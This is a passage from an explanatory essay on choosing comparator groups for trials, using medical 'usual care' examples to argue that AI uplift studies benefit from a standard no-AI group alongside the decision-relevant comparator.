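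*Early technology review* describes a panel that advises medical companies before they begin their trials. In one case, the panel told a company to change its comparator to something closer to current practice, which prevented a trial whose results would have been irrelevant to health professionals and to those who pay for treatment. A standard label can also hide differences between comparators. Many medical trials compare a new treatment with "usual care", which varies between clinics, between countries and over time. In *Selection and reporting of usual care comparators when designing primary care trials*, Dawson, Turner and colleagues (2025) examined 83 trial plans and found that some described usual care in much more detail than others. "Internet search" is a similar label, since it can include or exclude AI overviews, forums, videos and the chance to ask a stranger.

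The objection is correct about single decisions. A company that can afford only one control group should choose the one that matches the option it would reject, even if nobody else uses that control group.

Standards are still valuable. They let people follow a trend across many studies, which governments need to do even though no single company's decision requires it. They also limit a company's freedom to choose the comparator that makes its model look safest. The company in the three-group example could truthfully report an increase of 2 points and leave out the 7 points. If a standard required every large trial to include a group without AI, the 7 points would be public too.

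A standard comparator therefore works best when added to the one that fits the decision, as in the three-group trial. When the extra group is too expensive, researchers can still publish the task, the scoring rules and each group's success rate. Another team could run the missing group later and compare the results, although differences in the participants and the date would make that comparison weaker than one within a single trial.
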